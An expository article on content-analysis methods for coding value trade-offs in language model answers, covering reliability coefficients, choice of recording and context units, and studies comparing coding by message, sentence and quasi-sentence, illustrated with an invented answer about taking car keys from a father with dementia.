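# Choosing and Testing Coding Units for Value Trade-offs in Language Model Answers: Methods from Content Analysis

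## Content analysis, and why a long model answer is hard to code

Content analysis is a family of social-science methods for turning text into data. A researcher divides a body of text into units, labels each unit from a fixed list under written rules, and then counts or compares the labels to draw conclusions about the people behind the text, its readers or the society around them. Scholars have used it on newspapers, propaganda, folk tales, suicide letters and therapy transcripts. A newer use is on the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such an answer often serves several values at once, and sometimes involves a value trade-off, in which serving one value, such as safety, means sacrificing some of another, such as autonomy. To find out which value prevails across thousands of answers, a researcher has to label them, and so faces two old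 problems of content analysis: which stretch of text should carry a label, and whether someone else would have put the same label there.

### From counting lines to drawing inferences

Content analysis began in the early twentieth century, when students of journalism counted and compared the lines that different newspapers gave to topics such as foreign affairs or sport, as Riley and Stoll recount in *Content Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s. During the same period, literary scholars tabulated rhymes and the ratio of adjectives to verbs to settle disputes about authorship.

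The American political scientist Harold Lasswell moved the counting from lines and word types towards meaning. Rantanen, in *Lasswell's Propaganda Concept Goes to Court* (2026), dates the start of Lasswell's quantitative work to a series of prosecutions between 1939 and 1941, for which the US Department of Justice commissioned him to examine suspected foreign propaganda. One defendant, Friedrich Auhagen, was accused of being an unregistered German agent. Lasswell's team wrote down four aims of Nazi propaganda and checked the articles and editorials of several magazines against them. In *Today's Challenge*, the magazine of a group Auhagen had founded, 12.5% of the items were inconsistent with those aims, compared with 94.2% in *Reader's Digest*. A jury convicted Auhagen. The team's unit was the whole article, which suited the purpose well enough because the court wanted to know about the magazine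 rather than any one paragraph. During the war Lasswell directed a research division at the Library of Congress that counted how often key symbols such as "democracy" or "Hitler" were presented favourably, unfavourably or neutrally.

The practice is slightly older than its name, which Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, a collection of the field's early documents, first finds in print in 1940. Bernard Berelson, who used the term that year, wrote the first general textbook in 1952 and defined the method as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Ole Holsti's 1969 textbook put more weight on what a researcher may conclude from a description, and grouped the method's uses by whether they concern a message's causes, characteristics or effects. Klaus Krippendorff, whose writings shaped much of the later practice, put still more weight on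 inference. In *Validity in content analysis* (1980), he dropped both counting and the word "manifest" from the definition, and described the method as "replicable and valid methods for making inferences from observed communications to their context".

Manifest content is what a text states outright, and latent content is what a reader has to infer. Franzosi documents that Lasswell's group told coders to avoid latent meanings because they expected interpretation to reduce agreement between coders. Rantanen thinks the group lost a lot by this, because Lasswell had spent a decade studying the hidden force of political symbols and ended up counting words. Berelson conceded that the manifest meaning may not be the one that readers take away or that the writer intended. A model's answer can put safety first without using the word, by recommending a test, a lock or a phone call. Coding the values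 in such answers is therefore mostly latent coding.

### Codes, coders and manuals

A code is a label from a fixed list, for example "safety" or "autonomy". A coder is the person or language model that applies the codes. The coding manual is the set of written rules that defines each code and settles doubtful cases. According to Riley and Stoll, such instructions define each category in terms of the researcher's theory and specify which words or acts in the material count as signs of it. A manual for the values in model answers might define autonomy as a person's control over their own decisions and list some typical signs, such as asking for the person's view or offering options. It might then include a rule for coding a sentence that both offers an option and warns of a danger, which is usually the hardest part to write.

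Lasswell justified formal coding by contrasting it with impressionism, in which an expert reads the material and describes it without giving criteria or checking the judgment against anyone else's. A coding manual makes the criteria explicit but does not ensure that they are good, and as Berelson wrote, content analysis "stands or falls by its categories." Few projects can take their categories directly from theory. According to Franzosi, most researchers now draft some codes, try them on the text and revise them until most of the text fits.

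The resulting data can be unreliable or invalid. They are unreliable if other coders, working alone from the same manual, would have produced different data. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call the desired property reproducibility and set conditions for testing it: the coders must not confer, the units should be close to a random sample of the material, and another team should be able to find similar coders. Data are invalid if the codes don't capture what the researcher intends.

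Reliability comes first, because if coders contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. But reliable coding can still be wrong. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Similarly, two coders who label every mention of a doctor "safety" will agree perfectly, but both will mislabel an answer that recommends seeing a doctor so that the person can make an informed choice. Consistent coding can also mislead when the researcher ignores context. A later encyclopedia entry, also called *Content Analysis*, gives the example of American presidential nomination speeches, which changed greatly in form once radio carried them live. A researcher who codes a century of these speeches consistently but overlooks radio may mistake its effects for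 political change.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of reliability, the share of units on which two coders give the same label, is misleading because some matches happen by chance, and the share expected by chance varies. Two coders who label at random agree on half the units if there are two codes and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement rises much further when one code is far more common than the others. In an example that Artstein and Poesio discuss, 95% of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information. Coders who guess in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing.

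Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the luck. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what would result if each coder kept his or her own rate of using each code but applied the codes without looking at the text. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

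Both equal 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. Negative values mean that they do worse.

Suppose two coders label ten sentences. Coder A marks nine "safety" and one "autonomy", and Coder B marks all ten "safety". They agree on nine sentences, or 90%. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 for "safety" plus 0.1 × 0 for "autonomy", which makes 0.9, and so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. For alpha, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, pools the labels of both coders and gives a short formula for the case of two coders and two codes:

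α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₁ × n₂)

Here n is the total number of labels, d is the number of units on which the coders differ, and n₁ and n₂ are the number of times each code occurs. The coders gave the ten sentences twenty labels, nineteen "safety" and one "autonomy", and they differ on one sentence. Alpha is therefore 1 − (19 × 1) / (19 × 1) = 0.

Alpha is zero even though the coders agreed on nine of the ten sentences, because these data contain no evidence that they can tell autonomy from safety. Only one coder used "autonomy", for a single sentence, and Coder B marked that sentence "safety". If Coder B had also marked it "autonomy", alpha would have been 1. If both had marked every sentence "safety", alpha would have been undefined (zero divided by zero), since material in which only one code appears cannot test whether coders can distinguish two. Ten sentences are too few for a coefficient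 to mean much, and a full sample of answers has a similar weakness if they lean heavily toward one value.

Hayes and Krippendorff prefer alpha to kappa. They object that kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each code, so two coders who use the codes at different rates can score higher than two who use them at the same rate. The numerical difference is often tiny. In Artstein and Poesio's example of 100 utterances with 70% raw agreement, kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the coders' labels much as alpha does, is 0.341. Alpha's more practical advantages are that it works with any number of coders, allows missing labels, and has versions that also compare where units begin and end.

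Social scientists customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667. This custom is weakly justified. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.8 threshold to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was lower. To test what the threshold protects against, they generated 3,000 artificial cases with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate coders' mistakes, and trained a classifier on the result. Random mistakes did little harm, and the classifier scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high. If the real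 relationship in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. They advise looking at the form that disagreement takes and worrying less about its exact amount.

Alpha is also subject to sampling error, so a single estimate near a threshold is weak evidence of which side the true value falls on. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five coders rated 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81.

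### One answer, two codings

All of this arithmetic assumes that the units, such as ten sentences or 40 articles, have already been chosen and the coders only have to label them. With a long model answer, choosing the units is a large part of the work, as the following example will show. The answer and both coders are invented.

A user asks whether to take the car keys away from a father with early dementia. The model's twelve-sentence answer has an opening paragraph, a numbered list with a lead-in, and a close. The coders may use the codes "autonomy", "safety" and "honesty", and they leave a sentence uncoded if it bears on none of them.

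| No. | Part | What the sentence does | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening | Expresses sympathy | gap | gap |
| 2 | Opening | Notes the father's right to a say | autonomy | autonomy |
| 3 | Opening | Points out that driving keeps him independent | autonomy | autonomy |
| 4 | Opening | Warns of the risk of a crash | safety | safety |
| 5 | List | Leads in to the steps | gap | gap |
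| 6 | List | Ask him how he feels about driving | autonomy | autonomy |
| 7 | List | Arrange a driving assessment | autonomy | safety |
| 8 | List | Line up lifts and deliveries | autonomy | gap |
| 9 | List | If he fails and keeps driving, take the keys | safety | safety |
| 10 | List | Tell him that you did it, and why | honesty | safety |
| 11 | Close | Mentions that reporting rules differ from place to place | gap | gap |
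| 12 | Close | Offers further help | gap | gap |

Two coders read the same answer and reached opposite results about which value prevails. Coder 1 assigned five sentences to autonomy and two to safety, while Coder 2 assigned three to autonomy and four to safety.

Neither coder has been careless, because each of these sentences can reasonably be coded in more than one way. A driving assessment protects other people on the road, and it also gives the father a fair test before anyone overrules him. Lifts and deliveries preserve his independence once he stops driving, but a coder could just as easily code them as logistics. Telling him about the keys is honest, but it is also the last step in taking them away. A better manual could settle how to code each sentence, but only with rules that someone would have to defend.

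The coders agree on nine of the twelve sentences, or 75%. If a blank counts as a label, alpha is 0.65 and kappa is 0.64. Both values are just below the range conventionally accepted for tentative conclusions, so they are only a mild warning. But four of the nine matches are sentences that both coders left blank, and on the seven sentences that both labelled, alpha is 0.53.

Neither coefficient shows that all three disagreements shift the count from autonomy toward safety. Coder 2 counts one fewer for autonomy and one more for safety in sentence 7, one fewer for autonomy in sentence 8, and one more for safety in sentence 10. Together these differences turn autonomy's lead of three into a deficit of one. Three sentences are too few to tell whether this is a habit or chance, but if Coder 2 read hundreds of answers this way, the disagreement would be the patterned kind that Reidsma and Carletta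 warn about.

The counts are also open to doubt. Only sentence 9 covers what to do if the father's wishes conflict with other people's safety, yet it counts the same as the sentence about groceries. Respect for his autonomy may get more sentences only because it takes more steps to carry out. Riley and Stoll described the general problem long before chatbots existed. A frequency might reflect the strength of an attitude, how many people share it, or deliberate repetition, and a researcher cannot tell which from the number alone.

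Instead of tallying, each coder could give the whole answer a single label. Both might well say that autonomy governs until the father fails the test and safety after that, if the manual had a code for it. Content analysts have usually labeled smaller units instead. Riley and Stoll describe a two-stage procedure in which coders label small units and the researcher then recombines the labels into a measure of the whole. The sociologist Robert Bales had observers classify every remark and gesture in a group discussion rather than rate the whole discussion for solidarity. Louis Schneider and Sanford Dornbusch classified 46 works of inspirational literature paragraph by paragraph. Rules for a small unit can be more specific, and decisions about it are easier. But according to the same encyclopedia entry, arbitrary units can distort a message by taking its pieces out of context, as would happen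 if a coder labeled "take the keys" without the "if" in front of it. A researcher therefore has to decide whether coders should label the whole answer or its parts, and whether those parts should be sentences, list items, paragraphs, or stretches that the coders mark off themselves.

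## Sampling units, recording units and context units

Content analysts distinguish three kinds of unit, each of which the researcher chooses separately. A sampling unit is an item that the researcher draws from the population, here one answer to one prompt. A recording unit is a stretch of text that receives its own code. A context unit is the largest stretch of text that a coder may consult when coding a recording unit.

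Holsti's and Krippendorff's textbooks both teach these distinctions, and different rules apply to each kind of unit. Sampling units must be separate items because the researcher selects some and leaves out others. Context units may overlap, and one can contain many recording units, as Stemler (2001) explains in *An Overview of Content Analysis*. A recording unit can never be larger than its context unit, because coders cannot label text they are not allowed to read. The US General Accounting Office gave its staff this rule in a 1989 guide, *Content Analysis*.

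A second guide from the same office, the 1996 *Content Analysis*, has an example in which the sampling unit and the recording unit clearly differ. Evaluators investigating alleged censorship at *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper for the American military, took every issue (the sampling unit) of its European and Pacific editions from March 1987 and labelled each news story (the recording unit) by topic.

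Confusing the sampling unit with the recording unit makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose a researcher samples 100 answers of twelve sentences each, codes every sentence, and finds that half of the sentences serve autonomy. If the 1,200 sentences were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±3 percentage points. But sentences from one answer share a prompt and a line of thought, so they tend to resemble each other. If all twelve sentences in an answer always had the same code, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would be about ±10 points. If the correlation between sentences in the same answer were 0.2, the usual correction would divide 1,200 by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.2, leaving the equivalent of 375 independent observations and an interval of about ±5 points.

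Agreement coefficients have a similar weakness. Stemler notes that kappa assumes independent units, and that coding a school district's mission statement twice because two schools share it violates this assumption. Model answers also share a lot of text. If hundreds of them end with nearly the same offer of further help, coders will agree on that sentence hundreds of times, but this agreement will give very little evidence that their coding is reliable.

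Confusion between recording units and context units is harder to spot. A manual might tell coders to "code each sentence" without specifying how much of the surrounding text to consider. One coder then reads sentence 7 of the running example, the driving assessment, by itself, while the other reads it with the earlier warning about a crash in mind. If their codes differ, the difference lowers alpha and looks like a disagreement about values, although the coders were working from different texts. A coder can also easily make the opposite mistake, deciding that the whole answer favours autonomy and giving every doubtful sentence that label. Several of the twelve codes on the coding sheet then repeat a single judgment. The 1989 guide rules this out by requiring that the category of one recording unit not affect the category of another.

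### Five ways of defining a recording unit

Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* lists five kinds of distinction that can define a unit: physical, syntactical, categorial, propositional and thematic. They differ in how much work they take and in where coders may disagree.

A physical definition divides text by length, time or space, for example into blocks of fifty words. A short program can do this, and coders will not disagree about the result. But a cut every fifty words could easily separate "if he fails" from "take the keys". Krippendorff (2021), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that units such as pages or 30-second intervals can produce meaningless data. Stemler uses "physical" more loosely, for anything with a natural border, such as a letter or a poem. In that sense, the whole answer is also a physical unit.

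Syntactic units follow the divisions that the writer made. The running answer has twelve sentences, five list items and three larger parts, and software can find nearly all of them. Choosing a code for each unit is harder than finding its boundaries. The opening paragraph mentions the father's right to a say, his independence and the risk of a crash, so any single code for it leaves something out. For this reason, according to Berg, in *An Introduction to Content Analysis*, researchers seldom use paragraphs as units. The 1996 guide calls the coding of whole texts "almost always unreliable". This seems to conflict with the *Stars and Stripes* study, in which the evaluators coded whole stories, but a story's topic is much easier to identify than which value takes priority in it.

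Categorial units consist of expressions that have something in common, such as referring to the same person. Stemler describes one type, referential units, in which "President Bush", "the 43rd president of the United States" and "W" all count as the same thing. He recommends them for studying attitudes and values, which makes sense for a politician in the news. In the running answer, a researcher could collect every reference to the father, which would bring in sentences 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10. Working out what each pronoun refers to would take a little effort. A bigger problem is that this method would leave out the sentences about the assessment and the lifts, which concern the father but don't mention him. These are two of the three sentences on which the imaginary coders disagreed.

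To get propositional units, a researcher breaks the text into simple claims, which separates ideas that share a sentence. Sentence 9 becomes three claims: the father may fail the assessment, he may go on driving, and the user should then take the keys. Stemler's example is a school that promises social skills, responsible citizens and emotional growth in one sentence of its mission statement, which he would code as three recording units. This method is slow because someone has to rewrite the text before it can be coded, and two people will not always extract the same claims. Rewriting can also drop the "if" from the advice to take the keys, so the manual would need a rule that conditions stay attached to the advice they limit.

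A thematic unit is a stretch of text, of any length, that expresses one idea. Holsti defined a theme as "a single assertion about some subject". In the running answer, the idea that the user should try milder steps before taking the keys extends from sentence 6 to sentence 9, and no single sentence contains it. Themes are therefore the closest of the five units to what a study of trade-offs is meant to measure, but they are probably the hardest to locate. The 1996 guide tells evaluators to specify whether a sentence fragment or several paragraphs may count as a theme, and says that coders will still have to use their judgment. Definitions of a theme also vary, so two studies that both report "themes" may have counted quite different things. Berg's simplest theme is a sentence with a subject and a predicate. By that definition the running answer would have about a dozen themes, while a coder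 looking for larger ideas might find four.

Labour used to be a major consideration in this choice. In an evaluation for the US Agency for International Development, coding 280 interviews took about four person-weeks even with software. Training the coders took another two days, and developing the codes took several more. Language models have greatly reduced the labour of applying codes, so saving labour is now a weaker argument for simple units, but ambiguity is as much of a problem as before.

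### How much a coder may read

The code for any recording unit may depend on the text around it. Soares and Pinto (2026), in *Cortex*, summarise the approach of the French methodologist Laurence Bardin, who treats the context unit as the background a coder needs to understand the exact meaning of a recording unit. Anglo-American textbooks tend to treat the context unit as a limit on what the coder may use. Both descriptions matter here, because a coder may be unable to code a sentence with too little context, but may settle on a code before reading the sentence if given too much.

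A model answer has at least six possible context units: the sentence, the list, the whole answer, the user's prompt, the system prompt (instructions that the company deploying the model places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight) and the whole conversation, including earlier exchanges. The table shows how the interpretation of two sentences from the running answer changes as the coder sees more context. The last two rows assume extra facts about the case.

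| The coder may read | Sentence 7: arrange a driving assessment | Sentence 9: if he fails and keeps driving, take the keys |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | Unclear who needs testing, or why | Safety comes first; unclear what "he" might fail |
| The list | A test that comes before any confiscation | A last resort after talking, testing and arranging lifts |
| The answer | Also a response to the risk of a crash | An exception to the father's right to a say |
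| The answer and the prompt | An alternative to what the user asked about | A conditional yes to the user's question |
| The system prompt as well | Perhaps a referral that the company requires in every such answer | Perhaps a warning that the company requires |
| The whole conversation | Pointless, if he has already failed such a test | Respect for his wishes, if he once asked his family to do this |

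Sentence 7 cannot be coded alone, because the same line could appear in advice to a learner driver or to a firm that hires couriers. The list and the answer give enough context to code it, but as either autonomy or safety. The two imaginary coders had read everything and still disagreed. Krippendorff observes in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti* that a single passage typically invokes several connected areas of meaning, which suggests that this problem is common. He adds that those areas shift with context; for example, "colour" means one thing for a traffic light and another for a political party. More context will not settle how to code sentence 7, but a rule in the coding manual could.

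A coder would label sentence 9 "safety" after reading one sentence or twelve. The extra context does affect how much that code reveals about the answer. Read alone, the sentence puts safety first, but sentences 6 to 8 limit that priority to cases where talking, testing and other transport have all failed to keep the father off the road. The numbering also matters a little, because a coder could read the same steps under bullet points as five alternatives, one of them confiscation.

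The claim that attitudes and values look stronger when coders see more context dates to the early 1940s. Lasswell and two colleagues compared four ways of coding newspaper editorials that gave coders different amounts of text. According to the usual textbook account, an editorial leaned the same way under all four methods, but larger contexts produced stronger readings.

If the effect is real, it has two possible explanations. The larger context may correct mistakes, by showing the coder that a word that seems neutral in its own sentence is hostile. Or it may cause them, because a coder who has grasped the editorial's general line may read it into sentences that don't express it. Editorials mostly argue for one side, so added context tends to point the same way. But the running answer serves several values, and adding context to sentence 9 makes its commitment to safety look weaker. Researchers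 studying value trade-offs should probably not assume that the effect found in editorials will carry over.

The 1989 guide recommended small context units for a different reason. A speaker at a meeting may oppose a proposal at the start of a long statement and support it by the end, and the guide advised making the sentence the context unit so that analysts would notice the shift. But small recording units would reveal it just as well. A coder who reads the entire statement and then labels each sentence separately will record opposition first and support later, and will also know that the speaker changed their mind. A small context unit does offer some protection against carrying the speaker's first position over into the last sentence. For model answers, that protection doesn't seem worth losing the surrounding text, since so much of their advice depends on a condition stated elsewhere.

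How much context coders should see beyond the answer depends on what the researcher wants to infer. In the preface to his textbook, Krippendorff says that what distinguishes content analysis is that it analyses texts in the contexts of their use. A user knows the prompt and the earlier conversation but has probably never seen the system prompt, so a study of the advice that users receive can leave the system prompt out. Geisler and Swarts (2019) argue in *Achieving Reliability* that two people will interpret the same words alike to the extent that the context in which they interpret them overlaps with the context in which the words arose. The system prompt is part of the context in which an answer arose, so a study of which values a model favours needs to include it. Otherwise, coders may attribute to the model a preference that a company wrote into its instructions.

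### Coding segments alone or with the whole in view

Researchers who use a language model as a coder control exactly what it sees, so they face the old question of how much context to give a coder. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, argue for giving the model one segment at a time. Their extension for Google's office software, QualAnalyzer, takes segments from the rows of a spreadsheet, sends each one to the model separately with the same instructions, and saves the prompt, input and output together. Anyone who doubts a code can then look up the text and instructions that produced it. Lu and colleagues criticise the alternative of loading all the documents into a single request and asking for themes, which leaves no record of the passages behind each conclusion.

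They write their method as

yᵢⱼ = M(τ(sᵢⱼ, xᵢ,₁, …, xᵢ,ₖ₋₁))

where sᵢⱼ is segment j of document i, the x terms are optional context fields, τ is the template that combines them into a prompt, M is the model and yᵢⱼ is its output. With no context fields filled in, the model sees only the segment and the instructions.

Besides the audit trail, Lu and colleagues give two reasons for keeping inputs short. Models tend to attend more to the beginning and end of a long input than to its middle, and a shorter input leaves less room for invention. Neither reason applies strongly to a single answer. Twelve sentences are far too few for a model to overlook the middle, though it might do so in a conversation of several hundred exchanges. Too little input can also lead to invention, because a coder that receives only "arrange a driving assessment" has to make up who is driving and why.

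The trials of QualAnalyzer also provide limited evidence on this dispute, because both used an entire document as the "segment" and neither tested coding by the sentence or list item. In one, the model GPT-5.2 scored whole school essays. In the other, it read 23 complete interview transcripts and looked for three topics, including consent procedures. Two runs agreed perfectly on whether a topic was present in a transcript, and they gave the same number of mentions in 83–87% of cases. The model found each topic in about as many transcripts as the human researcher had, but it counted many more mentions. For consent, it counted 40 or 41 mentions in 23 transcripts, compared with 28 in the human codebook, which covered 30 transcripts. Lu and colleagues leave the cause open, but the prompt and the human codebook may have defined a separate mention differently.

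Coding each sentence of the running answer in isolation would give misleading results. Sentence 7 would probably be coded as "safety", since that is what driving tests are usually for, or as a gap. Sentence 9 would be coded as "safety" with no sign that it was a last resort. A reviewer could trace both codes to their exact sentences and still misunderstand the answer. Identifying an answer's prevailing value requires combining several segments into one judgment. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot handle codes of this kind, and they recommend it as a complement to reading the whole.

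A coder who reads the whole answer and gives it one label, such as "autonomy up to the failed test and safety after it", does much better on sentence 9. But the label does not show how the coder interpreted sentence 7, or whether the lifts and deliveries affected the choice of label. If another coder chose just "safety", the researcher could not tell which sentence they disagreed about.

However, a coder can read whole documents and still record which passage each category refers to. Soares and Pinto built Cortex so that a Gemini model reads the researcher's original documents and suggests categories in a fixed format that links each suggestion to its source text. The link identifies a passage but can't establish that the passage was the reason for the suggestion, and a human coder's quotation has the same limitation.

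The formula in QualAnalyzer already allows a compromise in which the researcher puts one sentence in the segment field and the whole answer in a context field, so the coder reads everything but labels only the sentence. QualAnalyzer saves a separate record for each code. For sentence 7, the coder sees that the assessment could serve either value and applies the manual's rule to choose the code. For sentence 9, the coder can enter "safety" in one column and note in another that the advice applies only if the father fails the assessment and keeps driving. The researcher can then work out the prevailing value from the separate codes and their conditions, or compare them with a label for the whole answer.

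Using the whole answer as the context unit for each sentence requires more reading. A model coding a 240-word answer this way, sentence by sentence, reads about 2,900 words of context. That is little extra work for a language model, and a human coder would read the answer once and remember it. The audit trail also becomes less precise, because the saved input contains the entire answer and a reviewer can't see which part of it shaped the code. Asking the coder to list the sentences it relied on would help somewhat.

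A coder who can see the whole answer may still use its general drift to code doubtful sentences, which is the risk that the editorials raised. A researcher can check for this by coding a sample of answers twice, once with each sentence alone and once with the whole answer in view, and then reading the sentences whose codes changed. If sentence 9 goes from "safety" to "safety, as a last resort", the context has made the code more accurate. If sentence 11, which only mentions that reporting rules differ from place to place, goes from a gap to "autonomy", the coder has probably labelled the answer's general tone.

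## How the size of the recording unit changes the result

Changing the size of the recording unit can change the result even when coders read the same text with the same context. In the answer about the father's car keys, Coder 1 assigned five sentences to autonomy, two to safety and one to honesty. Suppose the researcher now makes the recording unit the section (the opening, the list or the close) and asks Coder 1 to mark each value as present or absent in each one. Coder 1 reads every sentence as before. Autonomy and safety both occur in the opening and in the list, honesty occurs only in the list, and the close has none of the three. Autonomy, which led safety by three sentences, is now tied with it at two sections each, and honesty has one.

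This happens because a section gets one mark for a value no matter how many of its sentences serve that value. In the opening, the one sentence about a crash counts as much as the two about the father's say and his independence. In the list, the step of taking the keys counts as much as the three steps before it.

A simple formula gives an idea of how strong the effect is. If a share p of an answer's sentences serve a value, and those sentences fall at random, the chance that a block of k sentences contains at least one of them is

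1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Coder 1, p is 5/12 for autonomy and 2/12 for safety, so autonomy is two and a half times as common. In blocks of four sentences, autonomy would appear in 88% of blocks and safety in 52%, a ratio of 1.7. In blocks of ten, the figures would be over 99% and 84%, and the ratio only 1.2. If the blocks are large enough, nearly all of them contain every value.

The arrangement of sentences also affects the result, and in real answers it isn't random. If the model had put its two opening remarks about autonomy into the list, safety would lead autonomy by two sections to one, even though the answer would contain the same twelve sentences with the same codes.

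A researcher could instead record only the most common value in each section. This causes the opposite error, because a value that comes second in every section does not appear in the results.

| Recording unit | What the coder records | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | One value | autonomy 5, safety 2, honesty 1 | autonomy 3, safety 4 |
| Section | Every value present | autonomy 2, safety 2, honesty 1 | autonomy 2, safety 2 |
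| Section | Commonest value | autonomy 2 | autonomy 1, safety 1 |
| Whole answer | Every value present | autonomy 1, safety 1, honesty 1 | autonomy 1, safety 1 |
| Whole answer | Commonest value | autonomy 1 | safety 1 |

Larger units can also make coders appear to agree more. If both coders mark each of the three values as present or absent, they make 36 decisions by sentence and nine by section. They differ on five of the 36 and one of the nine, which gives an alpha of 0.58 by sentence and 0.79 by section. Nine decisions are far too few to rely on, but alpha rises here even though the coders still disagree about the driving assessment and the lifts. Coding by section hides this disagreement because other sentences in the list already supply marks for autonomy and safety.

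### The same discussions coded by message and by sentence

Gorsky, Caspi and colleagues looked for this effect in real text in *Toward a CoI Population Parameter* (2012). They took three weeks of discussion from each of 15 online course forums at the Open University of Israel, ten in the humanities and five in the exact sciences. They had the 664 messages (3,243 sentences) coded once by message and once by sentence.

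Their codes came from the community of inquiry model, which sorts what people write in online courses into three "presences". Social presence includes greetings and friendly remarks, cognitive presence covers working through ideas, and teaching presence covers organising and guiding the learning. The model divides these into ten categories, and the coders marked each one as present or absent in each unit, much as Coder 1 did with the sections.

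The two codings of the same forums produced significantly different results. The table gives the approximate change in each presence when the unit was the sentence instead of the message.

| Writers | Social presence | Cognitive presence | Teaching presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, humanities | One third lower | 50% higher | From 0 to 209 occurrences |
| Students, sciences | 22% lower | 50% higher | About the same |
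| Instructors, humanities | Higher | About the same | 35% lower |
| Instructors, sciences | Higher | 55% higher | 63% lower |

Apart from the jump to 209, these are changes in each presence's share of the total. The number of marks for a presence should never fall when coders switch from messages to sentences, because every message that contains a greeting has at least one sentence that contains it. But its share can fall if the other marks grow faster. If a student writes "Hi, all" and then spends four sentences on an idea, coding by message gives one mark for the greeting and one for the idea, while coding by sentence gives one for the greeting and four for the idea. Gorsky and colleagues explain the drop in students' social presence this way.

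The difference in results did not show up in the agreement between coders. A second coder checked a quarter of the postings in each version, and kappa was 0.89 by message and 0.91 by sentence, both excellent by the usual standards. A high coefficient means that coders can apply the codes consistently to one kind of unit, but the results may still change a great deal with another.

However, one pair of coders worked on the messages and another pair on the sentences, and nobody measured agreement between the pairs. The jump from 0 to 209 suggests that using different coders affected the result. A message contains teaching presence if any of its sentences does, so coders who applied the category in the same way could hardly have found 209 such sentences and no such messages.

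Gorsky and colleagues found that the person who checked the message coding had sometimes coded teaching presence where the main coder had coded cognitive presence. With the checker's codes, the count would have been 13 messages instead of zero, a difference they regard as ordinary fluctuation. But the checker had read only a quarter of the postings. If all 13 came from that quarter, the checker might have found around 50 in the whole set, and 50 messages could easily contain 209 sentences of this kind. The anomaly would then be due more to who did the coding than to the size of the unit, and the same could be true of some of the other changes in the table.

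In a cleaner test, one pair of coders would label the sentences and then work out the message codes from those labels, as with Coder 1 above, so that only the size of the unit differed. This test would not show whether people judge a whole message differently from the sum of its sentences, but a researcher could measure that separately.

One broad result, the share of social presence, barely changed. When the team coded by message in earlier work, social presence made up 61.75% of the total, and cognitive and teaching presence together made up the other 38.25%. Coding by sentence gave a split that did not differ significantly from the earlier one (p = 0.21), though in the humanities forums the difference from the earlier humanities figures was borderline (p = 0.05). Gorsky and colleagues found this stability surprising and suggested that the ratio might be constant across online course forums.

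Opposing changes cancel out more in broader categories, which may explain at least part of this. Adding cognitive and teaching presence together hides any shift from one to the other, which is the largest change among the science instructors. Pooling everyone also offsets the fall in students' social presence with the rise among instructors.

Murphy and Ciszewska-Carr (2005), in *Contrasting syntactic and semantic units in the analysis of online discussions*, found a similar pattern when they compared paragraphs with units of meaning. Two coders worked independently on 80 messages by ten participants in an online learning module. Each coder divided the messages into units of meaning and coded those, then later coded the same messages by paragraph. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the group as a whole but differed more for individual participants.

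Chance would produce some of that anyway. The participants wrote eight messages each on average, so a few changed codes could noticeably alter one person's profile while hardly affecting the total. But anyone judging a single model answer faces the same problem. Agreement between coders can be just as uneven. In *Identifying Sources of Difference in Reliability in Content Analysis*, a study of ten students in a month-long online discussion, kappa was 0.59 overall but ranged from 0.39 to 0.91 depending on whose writing the coders were labelling.

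### Quasi-sentences or natural sentences

Political scientists have had a similar dispute over election manifestos. The Manifesto Project has collected and coded parties' election programmes since 1979 to estimate their policy preferences (Volkens 2002, *Manifesto Coding Instructions*). Its coders divide each programme into quasi-sentences and label each with one of 56 codes, such as support for expanding the welfare state. A quasi-sentence is a sentence, or part of one, that makes a single statement. It resembles the propositional unit described earlier, except that nobody rewrites the text.

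In *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (2012), Däubler, Benoit and colleagues argued that the project would do better to use natural sentences, which end in a full stop or similar mark, because quasi-sentences depend on each coder's judgment. In one example, an Australian party's manifesto mentioned the need for "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The project's coder treated the sentence as one unit and coded it as support for environmental protection. Another coder could reasonably have split it at the "and" and coded the first half as productivity.

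Däubler and colleagues tested whether the extra units were worth having by comparing quasi-sentences with natural sentences in manifestos that the project had already coded. For each of 8,481 quasi-sentences, they recorded its code and the natural sentence it belonged to. They concluded that using natural sentences made the division of the text much more reliable, with no measurable loss in the resulting estimates.

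This may be partly because a quasi-sentence is often a whole natural sentence. A training excerpt from a British Liberal Democrat manifesto had 83 natural sentences and an official count of 112 quasi-sentences. Even if each of the 29 extra units came from a different sentence, 54 of the 83 sentences, or about two thirds, would have stayed whole. Splitting a sentence also makes little difference if both halves get the same code.

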